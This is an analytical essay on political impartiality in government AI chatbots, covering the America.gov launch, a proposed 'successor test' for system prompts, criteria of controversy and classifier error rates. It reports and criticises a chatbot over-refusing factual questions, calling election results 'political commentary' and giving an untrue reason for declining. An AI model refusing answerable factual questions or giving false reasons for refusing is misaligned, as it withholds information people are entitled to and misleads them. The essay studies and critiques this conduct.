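The subjects people most often ask GOV.UK Chat about, such as tax and benefits, fall on the administrative side of her line. So although the majority and the dissenter disagreed about a chancellor's remarks at a press conference, they would probably agree about a chatbot that tells people what they owe.

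### The altered emails

In October 2025, the US Education Department altered employees' out-of-office replies, a simple automated system for answering the public. Congress had not agreed on funding, and before much of the government shut down, the department had given the employees it was sending home a template. It said that they could not respond "due to a lapse in appropriations" and would do so once funding returned. Many employees used it.

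On 1 October, the first day of the shutdown, the department's deputy chief of staff for operations replaced their messages without telling them. The new text, written in the first person, thanked the sender and said that the House of Representatives had passed "a clean continuing resolution", a stopgap funding bill. It continued, "Unfortunately, Democrat Senators are blocking passage of H.R. 5371 in the Senate". Most employees had already lost access to their accounts. One who still had access restored the neutral wording, but a later test email to that account received the partisan reply again.

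The American Federation of Government Employees, the employees' union, sued on 3 October. Three days later the department changed "I am currently in furlough status" to "The Department employee you have contacted is currently in furlough status" but kept the sentence about Democrats.

On 7 November, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the union in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education* (2025). The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to voice opinions they do not hold. Cooper first asked who a recipient would think was speaking in the emails. The emails carried each employee's name and address, people normally write their own out-of-office replies, and the employees had no way to disown the messages. Switching to the third person therefore did not solve the problem.

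The department also argued that setting such a message was part of the job. Cooper agreed that employers can make staff deliver official messages, but found that commenting on the politics of a shutdown was not part of these employees' duties. He then weighed their interest in staying silent against the department's interest in using them to deliver the message, and found that the department had not identified any legitimate interest. His order covered only the union's affected members, unless the department could not technically separate their accounts from the rest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education*, last updated in July 2026, lists no appeal.

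The ruling did not cover websites. Several agencies had put similar messages on theirs, and the union's complaint, *AFGE v DOE complaint* (Democracy Forward, 2025), includes a screenshot of the health department's site blaming a "Democrat-led government shutdown". Cooper doubted that an IT worker who had to add such a banner could sue, because no visitor would think it expressed that worker's opinion. A chatbot's answer is much more like the banner than the email. The American case protected employees from having to speak for a party, whereas the German rule would have protected the party under attack, wherever the government published the attack.

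The two versions of the email also show why accuracy is not enough. Someone writing to the department about a student loan needed to know that nobody would reply for a while, and the original template included that information. They did not need to know that the House had passed the bill and that Senate Democrats were voting against it, even though the department's defenders could point out that both statements were true.

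### A successor test

The template would have worked in a shutdown under any president, but its replacement was usable only while Republicans held the White House and Democrats were blocking the bill. Officials could check a chatbot for the same fault with a successor test. They would ask whether the same instructions could serve the next government with only the policy documents replaced. The instructions include the system prompt, the list of permitted document types, the ranking weights and the guardrails.

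Suppose the opposition has promised to replace the fuel tax with a charge per mile. Officials could run the test on four questions a driver might ask.

When a user asks what the policy is, an instruction to give the rate, start date and exemptions from current guidance easily passes the impartiality test. After a change of government, the chatbot would give the charge per mile from the updated guidance. The instructions should also tell the chatbot to call a measure a proposal until Parliament has approved it, which is equally useful whoever is in office.

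When someone asks why the government did something, an AI system instructed to "give the government's published reasons, and attribute them to the government" can follow the same instruction after a change of government. The next government would have to delete an instruction to "explain that the tax makes polluters pay their share", because it contains the previous government's argument for the tax.

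If a driver asks whether the fuel tax is fair, the model could say that the government considers it fair, give any official figures on who pays, and leave the judgement to the driver. Under a new minister, the same instruction would have the model give the figures on the charge per mile, including any that embarrassed the minister. An instruction to leave out figures about the fuel tax's effect on poorer households would fail the test of impartiality.

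A user might ask a government chatbot whether the opposition's plan is better. An instruction not to rank the parties' policies would still be suitable after a change of government, when it would protect the party that had just lost power. An instruction to mention that the opposition's plan is uncosted would not, because if the opposition won, the chatbot would be criticizing government policy from the new government's first day.

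Taken literally, the successor test detects loyalty to one party but misses servility towards whichever party is in power. An instruction to "describe the opposition's plans as unaffordable" names no party, so the next government could keep it word for word and might be glad to. The same is true of "begin with the figures that favour ministers". Donnelly's speech covered this fault separately: "rubbishing the Opposition is not the function of permanent officials". Officials can close most of this gap by also asking whether today's ministers would accept the same instructions the day after losing an election. Few would want a government chatbot to call their own plans unaffordable. But ministers of every party may tolerate the selective use of favourable figures, so for those officials have to rely on the propriety test of objectivity.

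The successor test also doesn't check the documents the system draws on. The propriety guidance tells officials to remove party-political messages from ministers' speeches before publishing them on GOV.UK. But if a department leaves a slogan on its fuel-tax page, the system can give a partisan answer even if its instructions pass the test.

Officials could run the test without waiting for an election. They could write mock guidance for the charge per mile, load it in place of the fuel-tax pages, ask the same questions and check whether the chatbot explains both policies with equal care. This would be most useful where one party has governed for a long time. *Political Impartiality* observes that officials find it harder to stay impartial when power seldom changes hands, and cites Scotland under successive Scottish National Party governments.

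### What elected leaders may decide

Voters choose ministers but not the team that writes a system prompt. One could reasonably object that elected leaders are therefore entitled to shape what their government says, and that officials who stop them are putting their own preferences above the public's. British guidance supports much of this argument. Under it, a government has the right to expect its departments to further its policies, however controversial.

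The successor test leaves ministers most of this power. They decide the policy, the reasons for it and the documents that explain it, and a chatbot that serves them properly will present all of these. They can ask for shorter answers or a friendlier tone. They can also attack the opposition in speeches, interviews and party leaflets. But winning an election does not entitle a party to an advantage in the next one, so ministers may not use the chatbot to help their party keep power. Every taxpayer pays for the service, and many people need it to deal with the state.

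Wallrabenstein's version of the objection is harder to answer. If neutral wording hides political choices, a calm official chatbot may be more misleading than an openly partisan minister. A driver who reads that the tax "ensures that costs are shared appropriately" may not notice that somebody chose this definition of "appropriately" over another. But this is an argument for attributing political judgments to the government, not for letting the chatbot take sides. If the chatbot says "The government considers the tax fair because people who drive more pay more", the driver can see who made the choice and why, and can vote accordingly.

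Attributing a claim to the government can itself be a way to mislead people. *Political Impartiality* says that officials under pressure to say something doubtful often begin with "The government believes that", which "can be followed by any old nonsense". If ministers claimed that the tax would cost nobody anything, a chatbot that put those words before the claim would report their position correctly but still mislead a driver about to pay the tax, unless it also gave the rate.

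## Declining political questions and telling the truth

An official chatbot can also mislead people by declining to answer. Officials practise reticence, which means not giving personal or party-political opinions, but they also have a duty to be honest. A clerk can usually fulfil both duties by giving a figure without commenting on how it reflects on the minister. In the United States, the two duties openly conflicted in September 2026, when the government's new chatbot gave accurate answers that embarrassed the president and then, for some users, stopped giving them.

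### The launch of America.gov

President Donald Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. The site greets visitors with "Whatever you need from government, start here." Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, runs it. The chatbot uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. It draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages it used. Applications for services such as Medicare and passports are due to follow in 2027.

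Reporters first asked the chatbot about the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reports that the chatbot said Joe Biden had won, citing the National Archives' electoral vote count of 306 to 232. When the Associated Press asked about fraud, the chatbot said federal records showed no sign of fraud large enough to change the result, although isolated election crimes had occurred. Trump has called climate change a hoax, but Weissert reported that the chatbot cited federal science pages in saying that "recent warming is largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions". Asked about a third term, the chatbot cited the constitutional limit of two elections, noted that Trump had already won two, and added, "I am not giving legal advice."

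In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) found that the chatbot also contradicted Trump on the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and on Barack Obama's birthplace.

Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, a newsletter article critical of the president, tested the chatbot on Trump's statistical claims. Asked whether grocery prices had come way down, it replied that official prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. Asked whether tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden, it gave a count of 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023. That figure covers only one year and one type of bankruptcy, but it is so far below Trump's number that these limits hardly matter.

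In August 2025, the AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's social media network, had already contradicted him in a similar way on tariffs, the 2020 election and 6 January, according to *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025). A private network may stop its own search tool from giving such answers without breaching any duty of officials, but America.gov answers under the government's name.

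### Refusals that came and went

The chatbot's answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It replied that it could not answer "political questions" when asked again about the 2020 election. The Associated Press got the same response when it asked whether Trump had been impeached or had felony convictions. That afternoon the chatbot also declined to answer Legum's question about grocery prices.

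Even then, the chatbot did not refuse everyone. Marc Elias, a lawyer whose firm is suing the administration on behalf of the Democratic Party, tried the site the same afternoon and was told plainly that Biden had won, according to *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies* in his newsletter, Democracy Docket. Legum wrote that the chatbot was answering such questions again by the evening.

On Wednesday morning, some users got refusals again. At about 9:15, Lotz asked who had won in 2020. The reply began "I only answer questions about U.S. government services and official information" and continued "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in northwest Arkansas got the electoral vote count. In Jacksonville, Florida, the response depended on whether the user asked who won or what federal sources say about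 who won. By the time Axios published her article that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers about the election, 6 January and Obama's birthplace.

Reports conflict on whether the US government's chatbot would still answer questions about inflation. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, reports that on Wednesday the chatbot refused to discuss fraud in 2020 but corrected Trump's claim about record inflation under Biden: "'Worst inflation ever' is not supported by the official CPI [consumer price index] record." CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found the same day that it would no longer answer questions about inflation, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Both accounts may be right, since the reporters worded their questions differently and may have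 asked them at different times that day.

The White House told Axios that updates to the site would continue, to give Americans "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The statement did not mention the refusals. The GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails.

### What could have caused them

Fortune ran the Associated Press story under a headline blaming the White House, and Raw Story's headline used the word "reprogrammed". The articles do not establish either claim, and Agence France-Presse said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. Lotz collected the competing explanations from people who know such systems.

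Somebody may have changed the chatbot's instructions or guardrails. This fits the timing, because the refusals began during the launch and affected several subjects at once. It does not explain why Elias and the reporter in Arkansas got answers when others did not, unless the change reached only some users or the models followed it unevenly.

Chance would explain the unevenness better. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal government's personnel office, told Axios that some factual questions may lie on the edge of what a model treats as "too political", so that it answers or declines "purely probabilistically". That would also explain why small differences in wording matter. But chance is a weaker explanation for what happened to the Associated Press, when a question that had worked earlier in the day failed along with two others.

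Nesting also pointed out that Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently, so the answer users got may have depended on which model handled it. He also mentioned caching, which is storing an answer and reusing it when later users ask the same question. America.gov may reuse some answers for up to two hours. Caching could have kept giving users old answers after a change, or given many people the same refusal, but it could not have produced the first refusal.

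These explanations are compatible. Staff could have told the models to avoid political commentary, and the models could then have applied that vague phrase differently from one question to the next. This fits the reports fairly well, but nobody outside the government can confirm it without seeing the instructions and a record of when they changed. Even proof of a change would not reveal its motive, since a nervous engineer might add a ban on politics to keep the site out of the news. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, said probability might be the cause, but also that the guardrails could be making answers "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants".

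A week later, the chatbot answered many awkward questions but declined others. For *Trump's A.I. chatbot rewrites arts agencies' words*, Schrader (2026) put about 40 questions to it on 6 October, mostly about arts funding, copyright and the Smithsonian museums, and repeated several after midnight. It rejected three false premises he had planted and gave an accurate budget history of the National Endowment for the Arts. When asked whether anyone had ever sued Trump over art, it called him "a private individual" and declined to answer. It also would not list its internal instructions.

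Schrader found a subtler change in the summaries. On launch day, Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the chatbot used the new term even when summarising agency pages that still used the old one. When Schrader asked for an exact quotation, the chatbot gave the agency's own words.

Discussion of the site has since extended to benefits. At the end of October, *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) described a proposal to rebuild the systems that determine eligibility for federal and state programmes.

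### The argument for refusing

Whatever caused the refusals, someone could defend them with an argument that sounds like ordinary civil service practice: officials do not comment on party politics, the parties dispute who won in 2020, and only silence avoids taking a side on a disputed question, so an impartial chatbot should stay silent.

The premise about officials is true of opinions and of anything meant to win votes, but not of facts. Under Britain's rules, officials who appear before committees should keep to fact and explanation, and the result of an election is a fact. Reading out a six-year-old vote count is also hard to construe as political activity under the Hatch Act.

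The parties do disagree, but that is only a fact about politicians. The Associated Press noted that repeated audits and recounts found no significant fraud, and that Trump's own administration had called the election clean. It is hard to say how much disagreement makes a matter controversial, but one politician's denial cannot be enough. If it were, politicians could remove any figure from official information by contradicting it. For example, if a minister denied that the fuel tax had raised the price of petrol, the chatbot would have to stop telling drivers that price. The refusal to answer about groceries came close to this.

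An official can give an answer that helps one political side without taking that side. Government statisticians publish unemployment figures every month, and each release is useful to somebody's campaign. They remain impartial because they would have published the figure whichever way it moved.

Whether silence is neutral depends on what the service has invited people to ask. If a tax clerk declined to discuss an election, nobody would draw any conclusion about the election from that. But America.gov offers help with whatever people need from government, and its answer on Tuesday came from the National Archives. A user who asks who won and gets a refusal could reasonably conclude that the government considers the result unsettled.

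The wording of the refusal Lotz received makes this worse. It described election results as "political commentary", which a certified result is not. It also claimed that the chatbot answers questions about official information, while withholding some of that information. Together, these statements misled her more than no response would have.

### Three requests that the word "political" confuses

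Much of the trouble comes from calling anything that involves politicians "political." For an official, a question is political if any answer would help or harm a party. "Which party should I vote for?" and "How can Republicans keep the Senate?" are both political in this sense, and no official chatbot should answer them.

No record can settle a question of opinion, such as "Was Trump right to contest the result?" The chatbot can treat it like a question about whether the fuel tax is fair, and report any published government view as the government's own.

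"Who won the 2020 election?" is a factual question with political consequences. The answer is on record and would be the same if the other party were in office. As a rough check, an official can ask whether a change of government should change the answer. If it should not, the question is probably factual, however much one side dislikes the answer.

People often ask for a fact and a judgement in the same question. Someone who asks "Did Trump lie about the 2020 election?" is asking both what happened and what Trump believed when he spoke. The chatbot can give the election result and the findings on fraud, and decline to judge what he believed. If it declines the whole question because part of it is a matter of judgement, it is over-refusing, which means declining a question it should have answered.

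Sometimes the system lacks the record it needs to answer. A New York state court convicted Trump of felonies in 2024, so a chatbot restricted to federal sources might have nothing reliable to cite. It can honestly reply that its sources do not cover state trials. Federal sources do cover impeachments, which Congress carries out and records, so the chatbot cannot give the same reason for declining questions about them.

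Refusal is therefore easiest to defend when a service is narrow. GOV.UK Chat answers from guidance pages, and few people would object if it declined to name the winner of a general election. If the GSA had built America.gov only for passports, benefits and campsites, it could have left out election history. There is a case for leaving it out, because chatbots make mistakes and a wrong answer about an election could do more harm than no answer. But this defence works only if officials decide which subjects to exclude, and tell users, before they know whom the answers will embarrass. At America.gov the limits appeared on the first day, during the president's speech, and then changed several times.

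### Honesty, and the fear of an official fact-checker

The argument for answering starts from the British Code's duties of honesty and objectivity. The American government has made similar commitments for this site. The executive order that created the portal promises that AI used with it will be accurate, reliable and transparent, according to Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), and federal purchasing policy asks for truth-seeking models. If the government holds the record and has invited the question, these duties all favour answering.

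Civil service rules do not require officials to answer every question. A clerk may decline because a file is confidential, the matter belongs to another office, or the clerk does not know the answer. In each case, the clerk can tell the citizen the real reason. An official who declined because the answer would embarrass the president could not say so without admitting a breach of duty, and would have to give some other reason.

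This suggests a simple test for a chatbot's refusals: whether the reason it gives is true. The reply about lawsuits over art fails because Trump was the president, not "a private individual". The chatbot may well have had a true reason to give, since agencies' websites are unlikely to track private lawsuits about paintings.

A serious objection to letting an official chatbot correct politicians is that the state would be entering the political contest by ruling on which of them are telling the truth. The state's staff work for one of the contestants, its rulings carry official authority, and every government would be tempted to use them against opponents. The White House already publishes a page that lists news outlets and reporters by name, with the headings "the offense" and "the truth". One entry accuses a television interviewer of repeating "heinous smears" about Trump. An official chatbot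 that took the same approach would be far worse than one that declined political questions.

The objection is weaker against a chatbot than against a government office that picks its own targets. Fact-checkers show much of their politics through the claims they choose to examine, but a chatbot's users choose the claims. On launch day, the users who drew attention were mostly journalists and opponents of Trump, who typed in his claims one after another. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted the chatbot's answer about 2020 with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration". His partisan post did not make the answer partisan, just as an unemployment figure does not become propaganda when a candidate quotes it.

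The objection does apply to some of the chatbot's wording. Trump often claims to have won the presidency three times, and one reply to this, "Winning twice (2016 and 2024) is not three presidencies," reads like a retort. A civil servant would have listed the last three elections and their winners. The chatbot also passed judgement on a slogan about inflation, when it could have given the highest rate under Biden and the highest on record and let the reader compare them. The user learns as much from the plainer versions, and the government avoids passing judgement on what a politician says.

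Even the plainest figures will sometimes show that a president is wrong. Officials could avoid this only by withholding any figures that a politician had made false claims about.

### Answers between silence and rebuttal

A chatbot can give a fact and its source without comment. For the 2020 election it could reply, "Joe Biden won. The National Archives records 306 electoral votes for him and 232 for Donald Trump." The user can check the source, and the answer includes nothing about Trump's claims or motives.

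Elias would object to a more cautious version. He complains that Trump's nominees for office say only that Biden was "certified as the president", not that he won. Elias is a partisan, but he has a point. Under the American system a candidate wins by getting a majority of the electoral votes, so the certified count is the evidence of who won. If a user asks who won and the chatbot mentions only certification, its answer suggests that somebody else may have been the real winner. The chatbot should say that Biden won and cite the count.

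Attribution helped the chatbot answer the broader question of whether fraud changed the outcome. No single table can settle that, so the chatbot was right to rely on what federal assessments had found. It also mentioned the isolated crimes, which a reply written to please Trump's opponents might have left out.

If a user asks only who won, adding that the president disputes the result, as some officials might want, would suggest that the count and the denial deserve equal weight. The chatbot should report the president's view and attribute it to him if a user asks for it, because explaining the government's position is part of its job.

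The chatbot could also refer people elsewhere by saying "This service does not cover election results. The National Archives publishes them" and providing a link. This is still a refusal, but it gives the true reason and delays the user by only a few seconds. It would have been a much better answer than the one Lotz received.

Schrader's test produced a good example of a partial answer. He asked whether the National Endowment for the Arts was disobeying the president's order by keeping the words "artificial intelligence" on its website. The chatbot declined to say, because that would be "a legal judgment I am not allowed to make", but it pointed him to a line in the order that exempts documents issued earlier, which gave him the text he needed to judge for himself.

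### When silence favours one side

Suppose a chatbot gives every fact that embarrasses the opposition and declines only those that embarrass the president. Even if each refusal looked like reticence and every sentence it wrote were true, the chatbot would still be partisan, because it would use a public service to protect one side's reputation. It would also fail the successor test, since few ministers would want the other party to inherit the same chatbot.

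To judge whether a rule about discussing election results is impartial, we should ask whether officials would apply it in the same way if the facts embarrassed someone else. A rule against discussing results currently helps President Trump, because he denies the result of the 2020 election, while a rule in favour of stating them hurts him. Any rule about 2020 will suit one side better, so the effect of one answer cannot show which rule is impartial.

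The launch-week reports cannot settle this, because reporters asked mostly about things Trump had got wrong. Their results are consistent with a chatbot that protected the president, but also with one that clumsily declined all questions about politicians. Somebody would have to ask about the other side's embarrassments as well to tell the two apart.

A tester could write 40 pairs of questions. In one pair, the tester might ask whether the House of Representatives impeached Donald Trump and whether it impeached Bill Clinton. In another, the tester might ask how much grocery prices rose in Trump's current term and how much they rose in Biden's. The tester would keep the wording the same within each pair and start a new conversation for every question. The tester would also wait more than two hours before repeating a question, because 20 identical replies might otherwise be a single cached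 answer.

The measure would be the difference between the chatbot's refusal rates on the two lists. If it declined 24 of the 40 questions awkward for the president and 4 of the 40 awkward for his opponents, the gap would be 50 percentage points (60% against 10%). If it treated both lists alike, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 21 points in only one test in 20. If Nesting is right that borderline questions fall on either side at random, the gap should be small. A chatbot that declined 24 questions from each list would be refusing far too many, but it would be treating both sides equally.

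A large gap could have more than one cause. The chatbot might decline questions because politicians dispute the answers, and one side might dispute more facts than the other. To check, the tester could include facts that the president's opponents deny. If the chatbot declined those too, it would be following a rule about disputes. That would be less sinister than protecting the president, but it would still favour whichever side was more willing to deny facts. The tester could also repeat the test after a change of government. If the gap reversed, the chatbot would be shielding whoever held power, and if it stayed in the same direction, the likelier cause would be a leaning towards one party.

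Counting refusals would miss answers that leave out relevant information. Schrader asked about an executive order on the Smithsonian that Trump had issued in July. The chatbot described it mainly as a directive about signs on National Park Service sidewalks and left out the order's finding that the museums' leaders "cannot be trusted to tell America's story with honesty and gratitude". A test that counts refusals would record this as an answer, but a reader would think the order was about signs. The omission also served the government poorly, because the finding was part of the president's case for the order and an official could have reported it as the president's view.

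Outside tests can show a pattern but not who caused it. To find that out, an inspector would need the dated versions of the system prompt and guardrails, and the messages in which staff asked for changes. Bureaucracy Times notes that America.gov does not save conversations, according to the site's privacy page, so they may be of little help. Not saving them is good for users' privacy, but it means that reporters' screenshots may be the best record of what the government told people about the 2020 election that week.

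## What counts as controversial, and who decides

Lotz found that some America.gov users got an answer about the 2020 election while others got a refusal. Officials who want a chatbot to respond more consistently have to define what makes a question controversial. Teachers have faced this problem for much longer, and philosophers of education have worked out most of the plausible definitions.

*What is a controversial issue?* (2012) explains why the definition matters in a classroom. Teachers should teach a settled issue directively, by steering pupils towards the right answer, and a controversial one nondirectively, by setting out rival views without backing any of them. They are professionally accountable for the choice. The builders of an official chatbot need a similar distinction, because the chatbot can state a settled matter as fact, but on a controversial one it has to attribute views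 to those who hold them or decline to answer.

### Three criteria of controversy

Under the behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if people in fact disagree about it. This criterion is the easiest to apply, since an opinion poll can show disagreement. Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, rejects it because "it lets in too much", according to *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026), a set of teaching notes on his work. Some people deny that the world is round, but no geography teacher should present its shape as an open question. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters would exclude flat-earthers, but any politician with enough followers could still make a fact controversial by denying it.

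Under the political criterion, an issue is controversial if the public values of a democracy, such as equal rights and freedom of speech, do not settle it. A state school may teach that racial discrimination is wrong, because those values rule it out, but may not teach that eating meat is wrong. This criterion appeals to people who worry that the state will use its power to promote one group's idea of a good life.

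Robert Dearden, another British philosopher, proposed the epistemic criterion in 1981. By this criterion, an issue is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason, given the evidence and standards of argument available at the time. The number of people on each side makes no difference.

Hand defended Dearden's criterion in 2008. His argument has roughly three premises:

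1. The central aim of education is to teach pupils to think and act rationally, which includes forming their beliefs according to evidence and argument.
2. If the evidence for a view is decisive, a teacher who presents the matter as open gives pupils the impression that they may disregard decisive evidence.
3. If the evidence is not decisive, a teacher who steers pupils towards one view has to use something other than good reasons to do it.

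Teachers should therefore teach as settled whatever the evidence settles, and leave the rest open.

Other philosophers have criticized most parts of this. Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, ask for more flexibility than a single criterion allows and recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher indicates a view without pressing it on the class. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, rejects two of Hand's key arguments but keeps the criterion for "momentous propositions", roughly those that, if true, would greatly affect how people should live. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate rests on false assumptions. Hand's *Revisited* (2026) surveys the objections of the intervening years and still defends the criterion.

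The first premise is the weak point for an official chatbot, because people do not contact the tax office to become more rational. Officials' duties of honesty and objectivity can replace that premise on questions of fact, since a chatbot that described a settled fact as open would mislead the person asking. But those duties cannot replace it on questions of value. An official who found the philosophical case against the fuel tax overwhelming should still not tell drivers so, because voters and their representatives decide such things.

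Some liberal philosophers have a similar worry about schools, and would limit the epistemic criterion to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that their position either has absurd consequences or undermines itself in trying to avoid them. He may be right about schools, but civil servants' restraint has a different basis, because they must be able to serve the next government.

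### Four test questions

The three criteria give different answers on some questions and the same answer on others.

| Question | Behavioural | Political | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine cause autism? | Controversial | Does not fit, because values cannot settle a fact | Settled: it does not |
| Who won an election whose loser rejects the result? | Controversial | Mostly settled, because democratic values require people to accept a lawful count | Settled once recounts and court cases are over |
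| Should net migration be below 100,000 a year? | Controversial | Controversial | Controversial |
| Should assisted dying be legal? | Controversial | Controversial | Controversial, unless someone thinks the arguments decisive |

The three criteria differ most on vaccine safety. Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but many parents still worry about one. According to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the philosopher Emily Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and a large part of the public from disputes in which experts also disagree with one another. A chatbot can make the same distinction by stating the finding plainly and linking to the evidence, without scolding the parent who asked. Whether vaccination should be compulsory is a question of values, and it is controversial by all three criteria.

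Whether an election result is controversial under the epistemic criterion depends on the date. If 300 votes separate two candidates and a recount is under way, nobody yet knows who won. A month later the matter may be settled, but under the behavioural criterion it stays controversial for as long as the loser's supporters dispute it.

The migration target is controversial by all three criteria. Net migration is the number of people who move to a country minus the number who leave, and neither evidence nor shared values can settle what that number should be. Officials still have to separate the target from the facts around it. Last year's official estimate and whether it was above or below the target are matters of record, so a chatbot should report them even if the government missed its target.

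Assisted dying is harder to classify than it looks in the table. British MPs have traditionally voted on it by conscience, so a chatbot rule that counted only disagreements between parties as controversial would miss it. Hand used the epistemic criterion to argue that teachers should treat the moral acceptability of homosexual acts as settled, and an official who found the case for assisted dying just as conclusive could use the same criterion to let a chatbot endorse a change in the law.

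The best rule for an official chatbot is therefore probably a mixture. Its builders could apply the epistemic criterion to questions of fact. When the parties or the public seriously disagree on a question of value, they could have the chatbot attribute each view to those who hold it.

### What British law treats as political

English schools already use a mixture of this kind. Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires those who run state-maintained schools to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to secure "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come to pupils' attention. Other regulations and funding agreements extend similar duties to independent schools and most academies. Neither section defines "political issue".

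A court supplied part of the definition in 2007, after the government sent schools Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The pack also held four short films and referred teachers to online guidance, according to the New Law Journal. The claimant, Stewart Dimmock, argued that distributing the film breached both sections. The court took "partisan" to mean one-sided, and political views to mean views expressed for a political purpose, such as changing the law or government policy.

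The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) is based on that case. It treats an issue as clearly political if it relates to ongoing government activity or if the main parties disagree about it, which is close to the behavioural criterion. Shared principles such as freedom of speech and opposition to racism are not political issues, as under the political criterion. Topics with a factual consensus are also exempt, much as the epistemic criterion would require. A teacher can therefore present the science of climate change as fact, but should give a balanced account of what to do about it. An issue on which the main parties agree can still be political if the public holds different legitimate views, so the guidance also covers cases like assisted dying.

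The definitions have survived a change of government. Nadhim Zahawi, a Conservative education secretary, introduced the guidance. The current version, *Political impartiality in schools*, which the Department for Education updated under Labour in March 2025, no longer has his foreword but defines a political issue in the same words. In January 2026 a Labour minister, Georgia Gould, called it "clear and comprehensive" (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2026). A critic in *DfE issues detailed guidance on political impartiality in schools* predicted in 2022 that it would make schools so uncertain and cautious that they would avoid political issues. If the critic was right, the guidance caused teachers to over-refuse.

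Broadcasters have a wider definition. The Communications Act 2003 requires them to preserve due impartiality on "matters of political or industrial controversy" and on matters relating to current public policy (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *RT v Ofcom*, 2020). In its Broadcasting Code, the British regulator Ofcom (2019) defines the first as issues that politicians, industry or the media are debating, and the second as any policy that a public authority is discussing or has already decided, whether or not anyone disputes it.

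That breadth does little harm in broadcasting, because the definition only triggers a duty to be impartial, which a broadcaster can fulfil by including other views. The same definition would be a poor test of when an official chatbot should refuse to answer. A chatbot that refused every question about current public policy, Ofcom's second phrase, could answer almost nothing, since fuel duty, passports and childcare all fall within it.

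Broadcasters can often achieve balance across a series of programmes. On "major" matters, according to Ofcom's training slides for staff, they must achieve it within each programme or across clearly linked ones. This stricter rule is the better model for a chatbot, because a driver who asks one question about fuel tax will not see the balancing answers given to other people.

In April 2025 someone asked Ofcom for the internal guidance its staff use to recognise a major matter. Ofcom's reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2025), enclosed a few presentations and explained that each assessment is "highly fact and context specific". People can reasonably work this way if they publish their decisions and others can contest them. This approach is harder to copy in software that has to sort a question within seconds.

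### From a definition to a classifier

GOV.UK Chat uses a language model as a classifier, which sorts each question into a category. The model makes some mistakes however well the categories are defined. How much those mistakes matter depends heavily on how rare political questions are.

On a hypothetical day, people ask an official chatbot 10,000 questions, 2% of which are political by the definition its builders chose. Its classifier blocks 95% of the political questions and wrongly blocks 3% of the others.

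| Hypothetical day | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other questions | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All questions | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

About 61% of the people who got a refusal (294 out of 484) had asked something the chatbot should have answered. The classifier blocks 95% of political questions and only 3% of other questions, but the others are so much more common that they make up most of what it blocks. If a fifth of all questions were political, the same classifier would correctly block 1,900 and wrongly block 240, so only about 11% of its refusals would be mistakes.

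Accuracy alone would hide the problem. This classifier classifies about 97% of the questions correctly, but one that blocked nothing would classify about 98% correctly. Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of political questions the classifier catches, here 95%, and precision is the share of its blocks that are correct, here 39%. The Government Digital Service used both measures to test the classifying parts of GOV.UK Chat, but its transparency record gives no figures, and the test questions are not public.

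Builders can usually reduce wrong blocks by accepting more misses. If a more lenient setting caught 85% of political questions and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the others, there would be 30 misses and 49 wrong blocks. Compared with the first setting, 20 more political questions would get through and 245 more ordinary ones would get an answer. That looks like a good trade, because a wrong block always fails the user, whereas the model may still answer a missed question properly, and a second check can catch a bad draft.

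Changing how the chatbot responds to political questions would help even more. The Government Digital Service already lets its model choose among response strategies, and one of these could be to give the facts and attribute any opinion. The 294 people would then get a slightly stiff answer to a tax question, a much smaller harm than no answer. The chatbot would need to refuse only a few requests, such as requests for advice on whom to vote for.

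All these figures also assume that somebody has labelled the questions correctly. If half the labellers think "Why is fuel tax so high?" is political and half think it is a request for information, engineers cannot measure the classifier's true error rate until the labellers agree on what counts as political.

### What testers found

Booth (2024), in *Government website gets a chatbot helper, but beware of 'hallucinations'*, reported for the Guardian that when journalists tested GOV.UK Chat, it could recite the building regulations and speak a bit of Welsh. It rightly refused to say whether Rishi Sunak was better than Keir Starmer, but it also wrongly refused to explain the corporation tax regime.

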